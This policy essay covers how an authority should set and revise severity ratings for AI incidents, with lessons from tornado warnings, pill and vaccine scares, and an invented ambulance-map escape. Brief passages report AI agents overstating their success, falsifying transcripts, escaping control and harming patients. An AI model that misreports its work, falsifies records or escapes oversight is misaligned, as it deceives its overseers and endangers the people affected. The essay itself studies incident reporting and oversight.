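| Audience | Cost of a needless alert | Cost of a missed alert | C : L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other hospitals with the software | An hour of checks | More wrongly ranked patients | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| Device regulator | An inspection | A dangerous product stays in use | 1 : 19 | 5% |
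| General public | Some patients avoid emergency care | Some patients don't ask for a second check | 1 : 3 | 25% |

L includes only the harm that the recipient could have prevented. It is large for a hospital, which can switch the model off, and smaller for a patient, who probably can't tell which software the hospital uses.

At a probability of 12%, the authority should alert the hospitals and the regulator but not tell the public to take precautions. A single alert level for everyone would be too high for patients or too low for hospitals. The severity rating should still be the same for everyone, and the authority can publish it without issuing a public warning.

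Software security has a working model for this, described in CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, in which organisations prioritise a flaw according to their role. A company that makes or uses the software chooses between "defer", "scheduled", "out-of-cycle" and "immediate". A coordinator, who helps vendors and researchers deal with a flaw, decides whether to decline the report, track it or coordinate a response, and separately whether to publish. The same flaw can be "immediate" for a hospital with an exposed system and "defer" for a company that never uses the affected feature.

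Audiences also need different amounts of detail. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, suggests separate rules for public reports, technical reports that let others reproduce the incident, and evidence in court. To protect privacy, public reports would use broad categories instead of narrative text.

If a separate urgent alert to hospitals leaks, patients may conclude that the authority is hiding something. The authority can reduce this risk by publishing the thresholds in advance and explaining that hospitals hear first because they can act on the information.

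### Overstated accounts of AI incidents

OpenAI's early statements about the Hugging Face attack understated the incident in several ways, but first accounts of AI incidents can also overstate them. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a post about hackers who had used its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 organisations and whom it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The original post gave the attack's speed as "thousands of requests per second". A day later, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". If "multiple" means about five, the first figure was at least 400 times too high.

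The correction did not change the number of targets or the small number of successful intrusions, so it is no reason to lower a rating of realised harm. It matters for potential harm, because defenders have less time to react to a faster attack. Anthropic gave both wordings and the date of the change, but put them at the bottom of the page.

According to Anthropic's full report, Claude also exaggerated its success during the attack, claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as a critical discovery. An investigator who relied on Claude's own reports would have rated the theft too high. Records written by an AI agent can also hide harm, as the falsified transcripts from OpenAI's tests show. Investigators therefore need to check an agent's records against the affected systems.

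A developer can benefit from a high rating, because a dramatic attack draws attention to how capable its model is. There is no sign that this incentive caused Anthropic's mistake.

In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated test, which had not happened, in which an AI-controlled drone killed its human operator. According to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), the story went viral and the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that a spokeswoman gave the fact-checkers the same denial directly.

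The Royal Aeronautical Society added a correction to its published summary of the talk on 2 June 2023. According to PolitiFact, the society said that Hamilton "misspoke" and had described a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible.

Even in the original story, no one was actually harmed, since the death was simulated. A rater who heard it from the officer in charge of AI testing would have had good reason to take it seriously. But a call to the Air Force is a much smaller step than a public alert, so it is worth making at a much lower probability, and in this case it would probably have settled the question. The right correction is to withdraw the report, as a drug company does when it learns that the patient never took the drug. Lowering the rating would leave a fictional event in the database. Hamilton's view that such a thing could happen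 belongs in a risk assessment, where people can judge the argument without a false incident supporting it.

### Where the comparison with earthquakes breaks down

Other agencies can check an earthquake's magnitude with their own seismometers, as the Chinese and Thai agencies did after the Myanmar earthquake. But outsiders often can't check an AI developer's account of an incident without its logs, and the developer may have to pay damages if the logs show that it was careless.

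*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, argues that fear of liability leads companies to hide the findings of their investigations. It cites evidence from insurance against cyberattacks, where companies and insurers sometimes prefer to involve lawyers rather than safety engineers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* adds that companies may underreport to protect trade secrets.

A rater should therefore not treat missing logs as neutral. Suppose an incident has a 10% chance of being severe, and developers hand over their logs within a day in 70% of harmless cases but only 20% of severe ones. If a day passes without logs, the chance that the incident is severe rises to

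(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 23%

The authority would have reason to act even though it had learned nothing new about the system. These percentages are invented. The effect would be smaller if most delays had innocent causes, such as a complicated investigation. An authority that records how long developers take to respond could estimate the real percentages.

People outside the developer also hold some of the evidence. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also note that a developer may be unable to detect harm spread thinly over many users. In the triage case, the hospitals could use their patient records to establish the realised harm without the developer's help. Abraham and colleagues suggest that governments support independent incident databases to check what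 companies report.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) expects reporting to work better when the people who report share an interest in fixing the problem, or when the law protects them. It suggests requiring developers to report and letting users report voluntarily. European aviation already uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting, protects those who report, and removes identifying details from the reports.

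Such protection can coexist with the fine for silence described earlier, as long as a prompt and honest report doesn't itself lead to a fine. But removing names would often fail to protect AI developers, because only a few companies make the most capable models and the details of an incident may reveal which one was responsible. Confidential reports to the government would protect developers better, but outsiders couldn't check the authority's rating.

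## How wrong first ratings affect public trust

Repeated false alarms probably make people less likely to act on later warnings, but estimates of how much vary between studies. An authority that overestimates this effect will withhold necessary alerts about AI incidents, but if it ignores the effect, hospitals and companies may stop reading its alerts.

### Tornado warnings in the United States

The strongest evidence of harm from false alarms comes from tornado casualties. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used a regression model to compare deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004 across areas of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. This ratio is the share of warnings after which no tornado occurred. Where it was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things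 being equal.

Longer notice of a tornado affected casualties about as much as fewer false alarms did. The researchers therefore concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes, or the reverse. Forecasters later raised their threshold for issuing warnings anyway, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. They now miss more tornadoes, but Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit.

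Casualty figures don't show why people died. The model assumes that people in areas with many false alarms ignore warnings more often, but those areas could also differ in ways the model doesn't capture.

Surveys have produced mixed results. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), a large regional survey, found that people who thought National Weather Service warnings were inaccurate trusted the agency less. People with less trust were also less likely to say they would take shelter after a hypothetical warning. But *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that in the southeastern United States, a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether its residents took protective action. Residents' estimates of the ratio were unrelated to the actual one, and those who thought it was high were more likely to take shelter.

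The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Ripberger and colleagues studied perceived errors and intentions, while Simmons and Sutter studied actual errors and deaths. People also disagree about what a false alarm is. If a tornado hits the next town, some will think the warning was wrong and others will think they were lucky.

A change in behaviour that is hard to detect in a survey can also have a large effect on deaths. Suppose people who ignore a warning are five times as likely to die as people who take shelter. If the share who take shelter falls from 60% to 50%, the average risk of death rises from 2.6 to 3.0 times that of a sheltered person, an increase of 15%. That increase is within the range Simmons and Sutter found, but a survey would need about 400 people in each of two areas to reliably detect the drop in sheltering.

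There is less evidence about earthquake and tsunami alerts. Some survivors of the 2011 Tōhoku tsunami said earlier needless warnings had led them to expect a small one, but they were recalling their reasons after the disaster. In Carnation, a Washington State town downstream of a dam, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded by mistake and found that "nobody's coming up", according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. But most people who evacuate needlessly before a hurricane say they would evacuate again, according to earlier research that LeClerc (2014) reviewed in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. LeClerc also cites a study of driver warning systems in which people tolerated false alarms better if they could recognise the cause.

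### An experiment with icy roads

An experiment can change the false-alarm rate and leave everything else the same. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked students to decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 in play money and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer advised students when to salt, using a different threshold for each group. Half of the students who got advice also saw the probability of frost.

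LeClerc's dissertation gives the full results for the 354 students in the analysis. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 6. A compliance score of 1.10 means that students who received advice made the advised choice 10% more often than students who received none.

| Chance of frost that triggered advice to salt | Share of that advice that was a false alarm | Trust: advice only | Trust: advice and probability | Compliance: advice only | Compliance: advice and probability |
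|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Students who received the most false alarms trusted the advice least and made the worst decisions. Roulston and Smith's model would suggest raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, but doing so made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Adding the probability of frost to the advice at the 20% threshold improved compliance and decisions, and probably trust as well. At the 40% threshold, students trusted the advice about as much as at 30% but followed it less, perhaps because it had missed too many frosts.

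The false-alarm rates ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment can't show how people react when nearly all alerts are right or nearly all are wrong. The students also had little to lose. Still, the result supports publishing a probability with an alert rather than sending fewer alerts, at least for small changes in the threshold.

In another of LeClerc's experiments, some students received poor forecasts first and more accurate ones later. Their trust did not recover when the forecasts improved, so an AI authority's first few alerts may have a lasting effect on its reputation. Students who saw probabilities trusted the forecasts more, even when the forecasts were poor.

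### A numerical range or a vague caveat

Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower.

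On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the single figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Trust in the people who wrote the report was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19. The researchers then combined all four experiments and measured the loss of trust in standard deviations:

| Wording | Loss of trust in the number | Loss of trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | 0.15 | 0.03 |
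| Vague sentence | 0.55 | 0.21 |

If trust follows a normal curve, a random reader of the single figure would be more trusting than a random reader of the vague version about 65% of the time. Compared with a random reader of the range, this falls to about 54%, which is close to chance.

The researchers also ran a test with 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article about unemployment. Giving a range made the figure seem less certain but did not significantly reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians. The word "estimated" had no clear effect on either, and in the online experiments it did not make people see a figure as uncertain. If an authority writes "an estimated 1,540 patients", readers will therefore probably not understand that the true number could be 180.

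*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in the source. A vague caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. Neither wording increased trust in any case.

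The findings vary. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted scientists less after reading a range for future COVID-19 deaths. They also cite an experiment on economic growth figures, in which a note that the estimate was likely to be revised had no effect on trust in the source. The growth experiment is the closest of these tests to labeling a severity rating "provisional".

A range may reduce trust only slightly, partly because readers don't pay much attention to its width. In one of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain the figure seemed. An authority that gives a range from level 2 to level 5 should therefore explain what each end would mean for patients. The experiments measured trust straight after people had read the figure, so they did not test whether a range protects trust once the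 figure turns out to be wrong, although LeClerc's results suggest that it might.

### The 1995 pill warning

A roughly correct warning can still do great harm if people misread it. In October 1995 the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots in the legs or lungs, compared with older pills. The absolute risk rose from about 1 in 7,000 women a year to about 2 in 7,000.

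"Twice the risk" and "one more case per 7,000 women" describe the same finding, but only the second shows that the increase was small. Pregnancy raises the risk of clots more than either type of pill does, so a woman who stopped taking the pill and became pregnant had a higher risk of clots than before.

The committee sent letters to 190,000 doctors, pharmacists and health officials and made an emergency announcement to the media. Mansour and Szarewski (1999), in *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'*, note that many doctors received their letter only after the media had reported the warning. The scientific papers had not been published yet either, so a doctor might have known no more than a patient who called that morning.

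The committee told women to finish their current cycle and then see a doctor, but many stopped taking the pill at once. The Independent's *The risks of telling all* reported that 12% did so in a Bristol survey, and that the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, a charity that carries out abortions, put the figure at 41%. The charity's figure is probably too high for pill users in general, because women who stopped and became pregnant were more likely to come to its clinics. A study published by the Office for National Statistics suggested that about one in twenty pill users may have stopped because of the warning.

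The abortion rate in England and Wales rose from 14.5 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 in October 1995 to 16 in June 1996, according to The Independent. A widely quoted estimate is that the warning led to about 13,000 extra abortions in the following year and a similar number of extra births, or roughly 26,000 unplanned pregnancies. The estimate assumes that abortions would otherwise have continued to fall. Ann Furedi of the Birth Control Trust, a leading critic of the warning, conceded to The Independent that nobody could prove the connection but saw no other convincing explanation.

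Researchers continued to disagree about whether the risk was real. According to a commentary described in *A Tale as Old as Time* (2026), which covered studies up to the end of 1998, three studies without industry sponsorship had found a higher risk and three with sponsorship had not. *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths* (2014) states that studies since 1995 have shown a higher risk. On that evidence, the committee's finding was broadly right, but it was announced badly. The announcement needed better wording rather than a lower rating, unlike the varenicline warning, which overstated the risk for most smokers.

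An AI authority could make the same mistake. If it announced only that a fault "doubles the risk of a dangerous delay", patients might avoid the emergency department, even if the risk had risen from just 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000.

### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Six of about 6.8 million recipients had developed a rare and severe type of blood clot, according to Advisory Board (2021). The agencies lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning about the clots.

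The U.S. pause on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine clearly damaged that vaccine's reputation. *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm vaccine confidence* (Jacobson, 2021) found that polls by YouGov, SurveyMonkey and the health research organisation KFF gave conflicting results on whether the pause also put people off the other two vaccines.

| Measure | Before or at the start of the pause | Afterwards |
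|---|---|---|
| Adults who considered the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe (YouGov) | 52% | 37%, then 45% in mid-May |
| Unvaccinated people wanting a vaccine who would accept Johnson & Johnson's (SurveyMonkey) | 47% | 19% |
| Adults who were unsure about vaccination or refused it (YouGov) | 40% | 32% in early May |
| Unconvinced people who worried about serious side effects (KFF) | 70% | 81% |
| Daily doses of all vaccines | About 3.4 million | About 3.0 million a week later, 2.0 million in May |

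Daily doses fell, but the harm done by the pause can only be estimated, because nobody could observe how fast vaccinations would have continued without it. Kohler (2022), in *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, a Stanford undergraduate thesis, estimated that the pause reduced first doses by 1.2 million a week. By that estimate, 11 million fewer people had been vaccinated by mid-June, which could have led to as many as 500 additional deaths from COVID-19.

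The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* (2021) offers another explanation, that most people who were keen to get vaccinated had already done so. The project surveyed more than 18,750 people in April and compared their intentions before, during and after the pause. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021) reports that slightly more of the unvaccinated favoured vaccination immediately after the pause.

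*Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) used census surveys and found no significant change in the trend of hesitancy among all adults, but people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety and effectiveness. The data end on 26 April, so they can't rule out a slower effect.

Hesitancy figures for unvaccinated people alone are easy to misread, because the hesitant share can rise without anyone changing their mind. If 60 of 100 unvaccinated people are willing and 40 are hesitant, and 20 of the willing get vaccinated, the hesitant share of the unvaccinated rises from 40% to 50%. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) found that hesitancy among the unvaccinated was already rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause. It rose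 by 0.4 points a day during the pause and then levelled off.

Europe offers a better comparison, because some countries paused the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 and others did not. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) found no significant difference in overall vaccination between the two groups, although people moved away from AstraZeneca's product. Vaccines were scarce in Europe that spring, which could have hidden a fall in demand. A large loss of confidence in vaccines as a whole seems unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

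Salmon and colleagues told people about the pause and asked how it affected their trust in the system that monitors vaccine safety. Their most useful finding is about who gained trust and who lost it.

| | Trust the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Don't trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| Pause increased trust in the safety system | 47% | 19% |
| Pause reduced trust in the safety system | 13% | 52% |

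People who trusted the CDC tended to see the pause as evidence that the system worked, while people who didn't tended to see it as evidence that the vaccines were dangerous. Averaging the two groups would hide most of this effect. An AI authority that has not yet earned much trust should expect a worse reaction to its first public correction than an established agency would get.

### False reassurance at L'Aquila

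Officials can also lose trust by telling people they are safe. In early 2009, a long series of small earthquakes frightened residents of L'Aquila, in central Italy, and a local technician claimed he could predict a larger one. On 31 March, leading scientists and civil protection officials met in the city to assess the risk. One scientist said that a large earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out.

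But in a television interview recorded before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, told the public that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He also agreed when the reporter suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine. Small earthquakes can't make a large one harmless in this way, because it would take about 2,800 earthquakes of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3.

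A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people. Relatives later testified that some victims would normally have gone outside after the tremors that night but stayed in because of the official reassurance.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge faulted them for a superficial assessment and misleading reassurance. Many scientists abroad protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, but the convictions were not for a failed prediction. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists, upheld part of the case against De Bernardinis and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later.

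The scientists' assessment was defensible, since most series of small earthquakes end without a large one. But De Bernardinis turned "unlikely" into "no danger", and the scientists did not publicly correct him before the earthquake. In the triage case, a first-day statement that "we have found no deaths" could mislead people in the same way. Adding "but we have not yet checked up to 1,540 records" would keep the statement accurate and make it much harder to mistake for an all-clear.

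### Trust in competence and trust in honesty

When an authority gets a first rating wrong, it mainly gives people a reason to doubt its competence. If it then conceals the revision, they also have a reason to doubt its honesty.

Stating uncertainty can affect the two kinds of trust differently. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) describes early American studies in which people read about environmental health risks. In the first, most participants took a range as a sign that the government was honest. In a follow-up, participants were evenly split on its honesty, and about a third thought discussing a range made it seem less competent. A later analysis of several studies found that 25% to 49% of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

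Many people may not separate competence from trustworthiness. In the BBC test, readers' ratings of the statisticians on these two qualities had a correlation of 0.80. But these readers had little reason to suspect the statisticians of hiding anything. The distinction probably matters more when an AI company reports on its own product, because readers know the company has something to lose.

### Whether an open correction preserves trust

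Many risk communication advisers recommend admitting errors quickly, and the evidence gives this some support. However, none of these studies compared openly correcting an error with staying silent about it. The US vaccine pause was public from the start, so nobody knows how Americans would have reacted if a newspaper had uncovered a quiet investigation. The pause was also a precaution about a real risk rather than the correction of a mistake. The experiments on uncertainty tested caveats given in advance, not admissions of error afterwards.

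The evidence suggests that openness usually does little harm to trust if the authority gives numbers and explains the cause of an error. It doesn't show that corrections generally increase trust, and they may reduce it among people who already distrust the authority.

An authority that stays silent about a wrong rating can preserve public trust as long as nobody discovers the error. Suppose, for illustration, that openly correcting a rating lowers trust in the authority by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and that concealing the error lowers it by 10 points if the error is discovered. Silence then loses less trust on average if the chance of discovery is below 20%. That chance is probably much higher for major AI incidents, which often leave traces on other organisations' systems. For example, outside researchers revealed the RubyGems incident about four months after it happened. Even when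 silence preserves trust, people who never hear of a correction will go on acting on the wrong rating.

There is little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 on whether the public believes what AI companies and regulators say about incidents. General polls about trust in AI don't show how one notice or correction changes people's minds.

Researchers could test this with an invented incident such as the triage fault. Participants would first read a notice that gave the severity as a single level, as a range or with a vague caveat. A week later, half of each group would learn from the authority that the rating had changed, and the other half would read in a newspaper that the authority had changed it without telling anyone. Each of the six groups would need about 360 people for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21 standard deviations, which is how much vague wording reduced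 trust in the source. Repeating the test with a notice from a company would show whether people judge a developer's corrections more harshly than a regulator's.

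## Rules for revising the severity of an AI incident

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that no standards exist yet for AI incident reports. An authority that wants to issue and revise severity ratings therefore has to put together its own procedure. Researchers have proposed some of the parts, including what a first report should contain and which events call for immediate escalation. The rest has to come from experience with earthquakes, medicines, software flaws and the Hugging Face attack.

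This procedure is for a public authority that rates incidents itself, on the 0-to-5 scale from the triage case. The developer supplies evidence and can argue for a level but doesn't set it. Similarly, the authorities of the country where a nuclear event happens rate it, according to Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*.

### What the first rating contains

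Sidhu and colleagues advise authorities to ask at first only for what a reporter can reasonably provide, such as the system's name, how people were using it, the kind and rough amount of harm, and the suspected cause. A fuller analysis can follow. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that a preliminary report should also separate observations from inferences, list missing evidence and keep any disagreement among investigators. Xiyue posted this early-stage proposal to invite criticism.

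| Field | What the authority publishes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Realised harm | The most likely level | Inferred from AI databases that mix realised and potential harm |
| Potential harm | The most likely level, separately | Inferred from the same problem |
| Range | The levels that probably include the final rating, for each kind of harm | Inferred from the Myanmar alert and Japan's 2011 tsunami forecast |
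| Confidence | Low, medium or high, with the reason | Published by Xiyue, among others |
| Evidence seen | Records examined and records missing; figures marked known, estimated or unknown | Published by Sidhu and colleagues and Xiyue |
| Version | Incident number, time and edition of the scale | Number and time published by Sidhu and colleagues; edition inferred from nuclear ratings |
| Next review | A date and time | Published by Xiyue |

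The authority should define what a range means, for example a 90% chance of including the final level. Otherwise two officials who judge an incident the same way could give different ranges, such as "2 to 4" and "1 to 5", and nobody could check later whether the ranges had been too narrow. For realised harm, the bottom of the range is the level of harm that investigators have already confirmed.

An official who has published a severity rating of 3 may read new evidence as supporting it, partly because a revision can look like an admission of error. To limit this anchoring, a second official can rate the evidence at each review without seeing the current level. The two ratings will sometimes differ by chance. When Wunder and colleagues had people rate software vulnerabilities twice, most changed at least one severity rating. A gap of one level is therefore weak evidence of anchoring, but the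 authority should explain a gap of two in writing.

Some companies would rather have no early rating than one that is too high. US nuclear industry representatives told staff at the NRC, the national regulator, that an overly conservative rating of a minor fuel fault could damage public confidence. Their trade association asked for measurable criteria and raised concerns about provisional ratings. Measurable criteria would help with AI incidents too. Public confidence is less of a concern if the authority publishes a range, because ranges did little to reduce trust in most of the experiments, though none of the experiments concerned a nuclear plant or an AI company.

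### When a rating changes

| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Review each open rating after 2, 15 and 60 days, then every 90 days | Inferred from the EU code's schedule for developers; these dates are only an example |
| Review at once after a triggering event | Inferred from the Hugging Face attack |
| Escalate a short list of events at once, even without confirmed harm | Published by Gomez and colleagues |
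| Raise a level when a higher one is more likely than not; lower it only at 80% certainty and with independent evidence | Inferred from drug safety and from missing AI logs; the percentages are an example |
| Have someone other than the developer approve a lower level | Inferred from drug safety; Xiyue also opposes self-certification |
| Keep every version, with its date and reason | Inferred from the National Vulnerability Database's change log |

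Fixed dates ensure that someone looks at a rating even when no news arrives. They are too slow for an incident that gets worse overnight, so these events should also trigger a review:

- Investigators find another victim or another affected organisation.
- A known victim's condition gets worse.
- Someone discovers that a record is false, or the developer misses a deadline for handing over logs.
- The same fault appears in another system.
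- A repair fails.

In the Hugging Face case, the list of outside victims grew from one to five within a week, and investigators later found falsified records.

The short list comes from the eight-question framework: weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights and loss of control. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) justify acting before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the eventual victims. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, which countries must notify of any smallpox case. Escalation here means bringing in senior officials and, where necessary, other governments; it doesn't mean the authority should rate the incident 5. Loss of control should include cases in which a developer doesn't recognise its own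 agents, as happened at OpenAI for nine days.

Lowering a level needs stronger evidence than raising it because the evidence for a low rating often comes from the developer, which benefits from that rating. A mistaken downgrade is also harder to discover, since people stop investigating the incident. But the authority shouldn't hide reassuring evidence while it waits for confirmation. Suppose the published rating is 4, with a range of 3 to 5, and new test results make level 2 plausible. The official can extend the range to 2 the same day and note that a downgrade is under review, but the most likely level stays at 4 until the downgrade is approved.

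A strict standard can also keep a rating too high for years, as happened with varenicline's boxed warning. When the authority issues a rating, it should therefore state what evidence would justify a lower one. It should also answer any downgrade request within a set time, such as 30 days.

An official who did not issue the first rating should approve the downgrade, with advice from an outside technical reviewer. In a framework for serious incidents that it has since replaced, NHS England (2020) barred people from investigating an incident if they worked directly with the staff who had cared for the patient, because people on the same team may share assumptions about what is safe. The body that paid for the care then checked the hospital's investigation. Reviewers of AI incidents should also disclose any money, free computing or model access they receive from the developer.

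The authority should never delete a rating. If an incident turns out to be fictional, it can mark the entry "withdrawn" and leave it out of its statistics, as European drug regulators do with nullified reports. Each revision should have a dated note beside the changed sentence.

### An invented incident from hour 6 to day 60

A developer is testing an AI agent on its own servers. At noon on a Monday, staff discover that the agent has escaped and logged in to the systems of a company that supplies maps to 12 ambulance services. They disconnect it and call the authority. Nobody knows yet whether the agent changed the maps.

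The ranges are in brackets.

| Time | Realised harm | Potential harm | Confidence | Public wording | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 6 | 1 (0–4) | 5 (3–5) | Low | "An AI agent gained access to maps that ambulances use. We know of no injuries, but nobody has checked patient records yet. Call an ambulance as usual. Next update: Wednesday at noon." | Escalate; tell all 12 services to use backup maps; order the developer to keep its logs |
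| Day 2 | 2 (2–4) | 5 (3–5) | Low | "The agent marked three open bridges as closed for 31 hours. The delay harmed at least one patient, who should recover. We are checking 640 ambulance calls, and this rating may rise." | Ask hospitals for records; appoint outside reviewers |
| Day 15 | 3 (3–4) | 5 (3–5) | Medium | "One patient has a lasting injury. We have checked 410 of 640 calls. The developer wants a lower rating for potential harm, but we need more evidence." | Refuse the downgrade for now; request the vehicles' location data |
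| Day 60 | 3 (3) | 4 (3–4) | High | "We have checked all 640 calls and found one lasting injury and no deaths from delays. We have lowered potential harm from 5 to 4 because most drivers ignored the false closures." | Approve the downgrade; set a date to test the repair |

At hour 6, the loss of control is enough to escalate the incident, even though there is no confirmed harm. The ambulance services can easily switch maps, so the authority warns them before it knows whether the maps are wrong. The public needs different advice, because someone who fears a late ambulance might not call one.

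The authority raises the rating for realised harm to 3 on day 11, when a hospital finds that a stroke patient arrived late and has a lasting disability. A new victim is a triggering event, so the authority doesn't wait for the review on day 15.

The developer then asks the authority to lower the potential harm rating to 3. It has interviewed 12 drivers, who all say they ignored the false closures. The authority adds the interviews to the record but keeps the rating at 5, because the developer chose the drivers and 230 calls are still unchecked. The published range already includes 3.

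By day 60 the outside reviewers have location data for every call. Drivers took their normal route on 602 calls, and on the other 38 the ambulance arrived seven minutes late on average. The services train drivers to trust what they see on the road over the map, so a safeguard, not just luck, kept most calls from being delayed. Still, one of the 38 delays could have caused a death, so the authority settles on a severity rating of 4.

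The first estimate of realised harm was two levels too low and the first estimate of potential harm was one level too high, but the range for each included its final level. A hospital that read only the "1" at hour 6 could have decided not to check its records, while the range up to 4 gave it a reason to check them.

The agent had entered through a software flaw that other companies had not yet fixed, so the authority left the details out of the hour 6 notice. The authority recorded that it was withholding technical details to prevent further attacks and would reconsider on day 15. By then the companies had fixed the flaw, and the authority published the details.

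Xiyue suggests that officials should tie secrecy to a specific risk and review it later. A security reason for withholding details of an incident rarely requires hiding its severity level as well. If even the existence of an incident has to stay secret for a time, the authority can rate it in a sealed, dated record and let an outside body with security clearance inspect the record. Otherwise nobody could tell later whether officials had rewritten the first rating.

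### Near misses and too many reports

GovAI's September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations for US states and the EU. The right-hand column is an inference about how each would help with ratings.

| GovAI's recommendation | Use in rating severity |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The authority can rate potential harm before anyone gets hurt |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Reports would include escapes like the one that led to Hugging Face |
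| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | Downgrades no longer depend on the developer's account |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | The developer's logs arrive sooner |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Later reviewers can check the first rating |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | Fear of penalties causes less delay |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | A failed repair triggers a review |

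Near misses would probably make up most of the reports if AI incidents followed the same pattern as hospital incidents. Wei and Heim's design study of reporting systems in nine US industries cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

Overly broad definitions would make serious harms harder to spot, according to *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The forum prefers voluntary channels for many near misses. It also warns that deadlines set on the assumption that a company has already found the root cause can produce premature and unreliable reports.

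The work each report requires matters more than the number of reports. If an official needs ten minutes to sort a short form, 820 forms take about 137 hours, or less than four weeks for one person. If each needs a three-day investigation, they take about 11 working years. The authority should investigate near misses that could have reached level 4 or 5 and only sort the rest, apart from a random sample that it checks more closely. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests other ways to reduce the work, such as letting companies combine reports, or send a simple notice during an emergency and the details afterwards.

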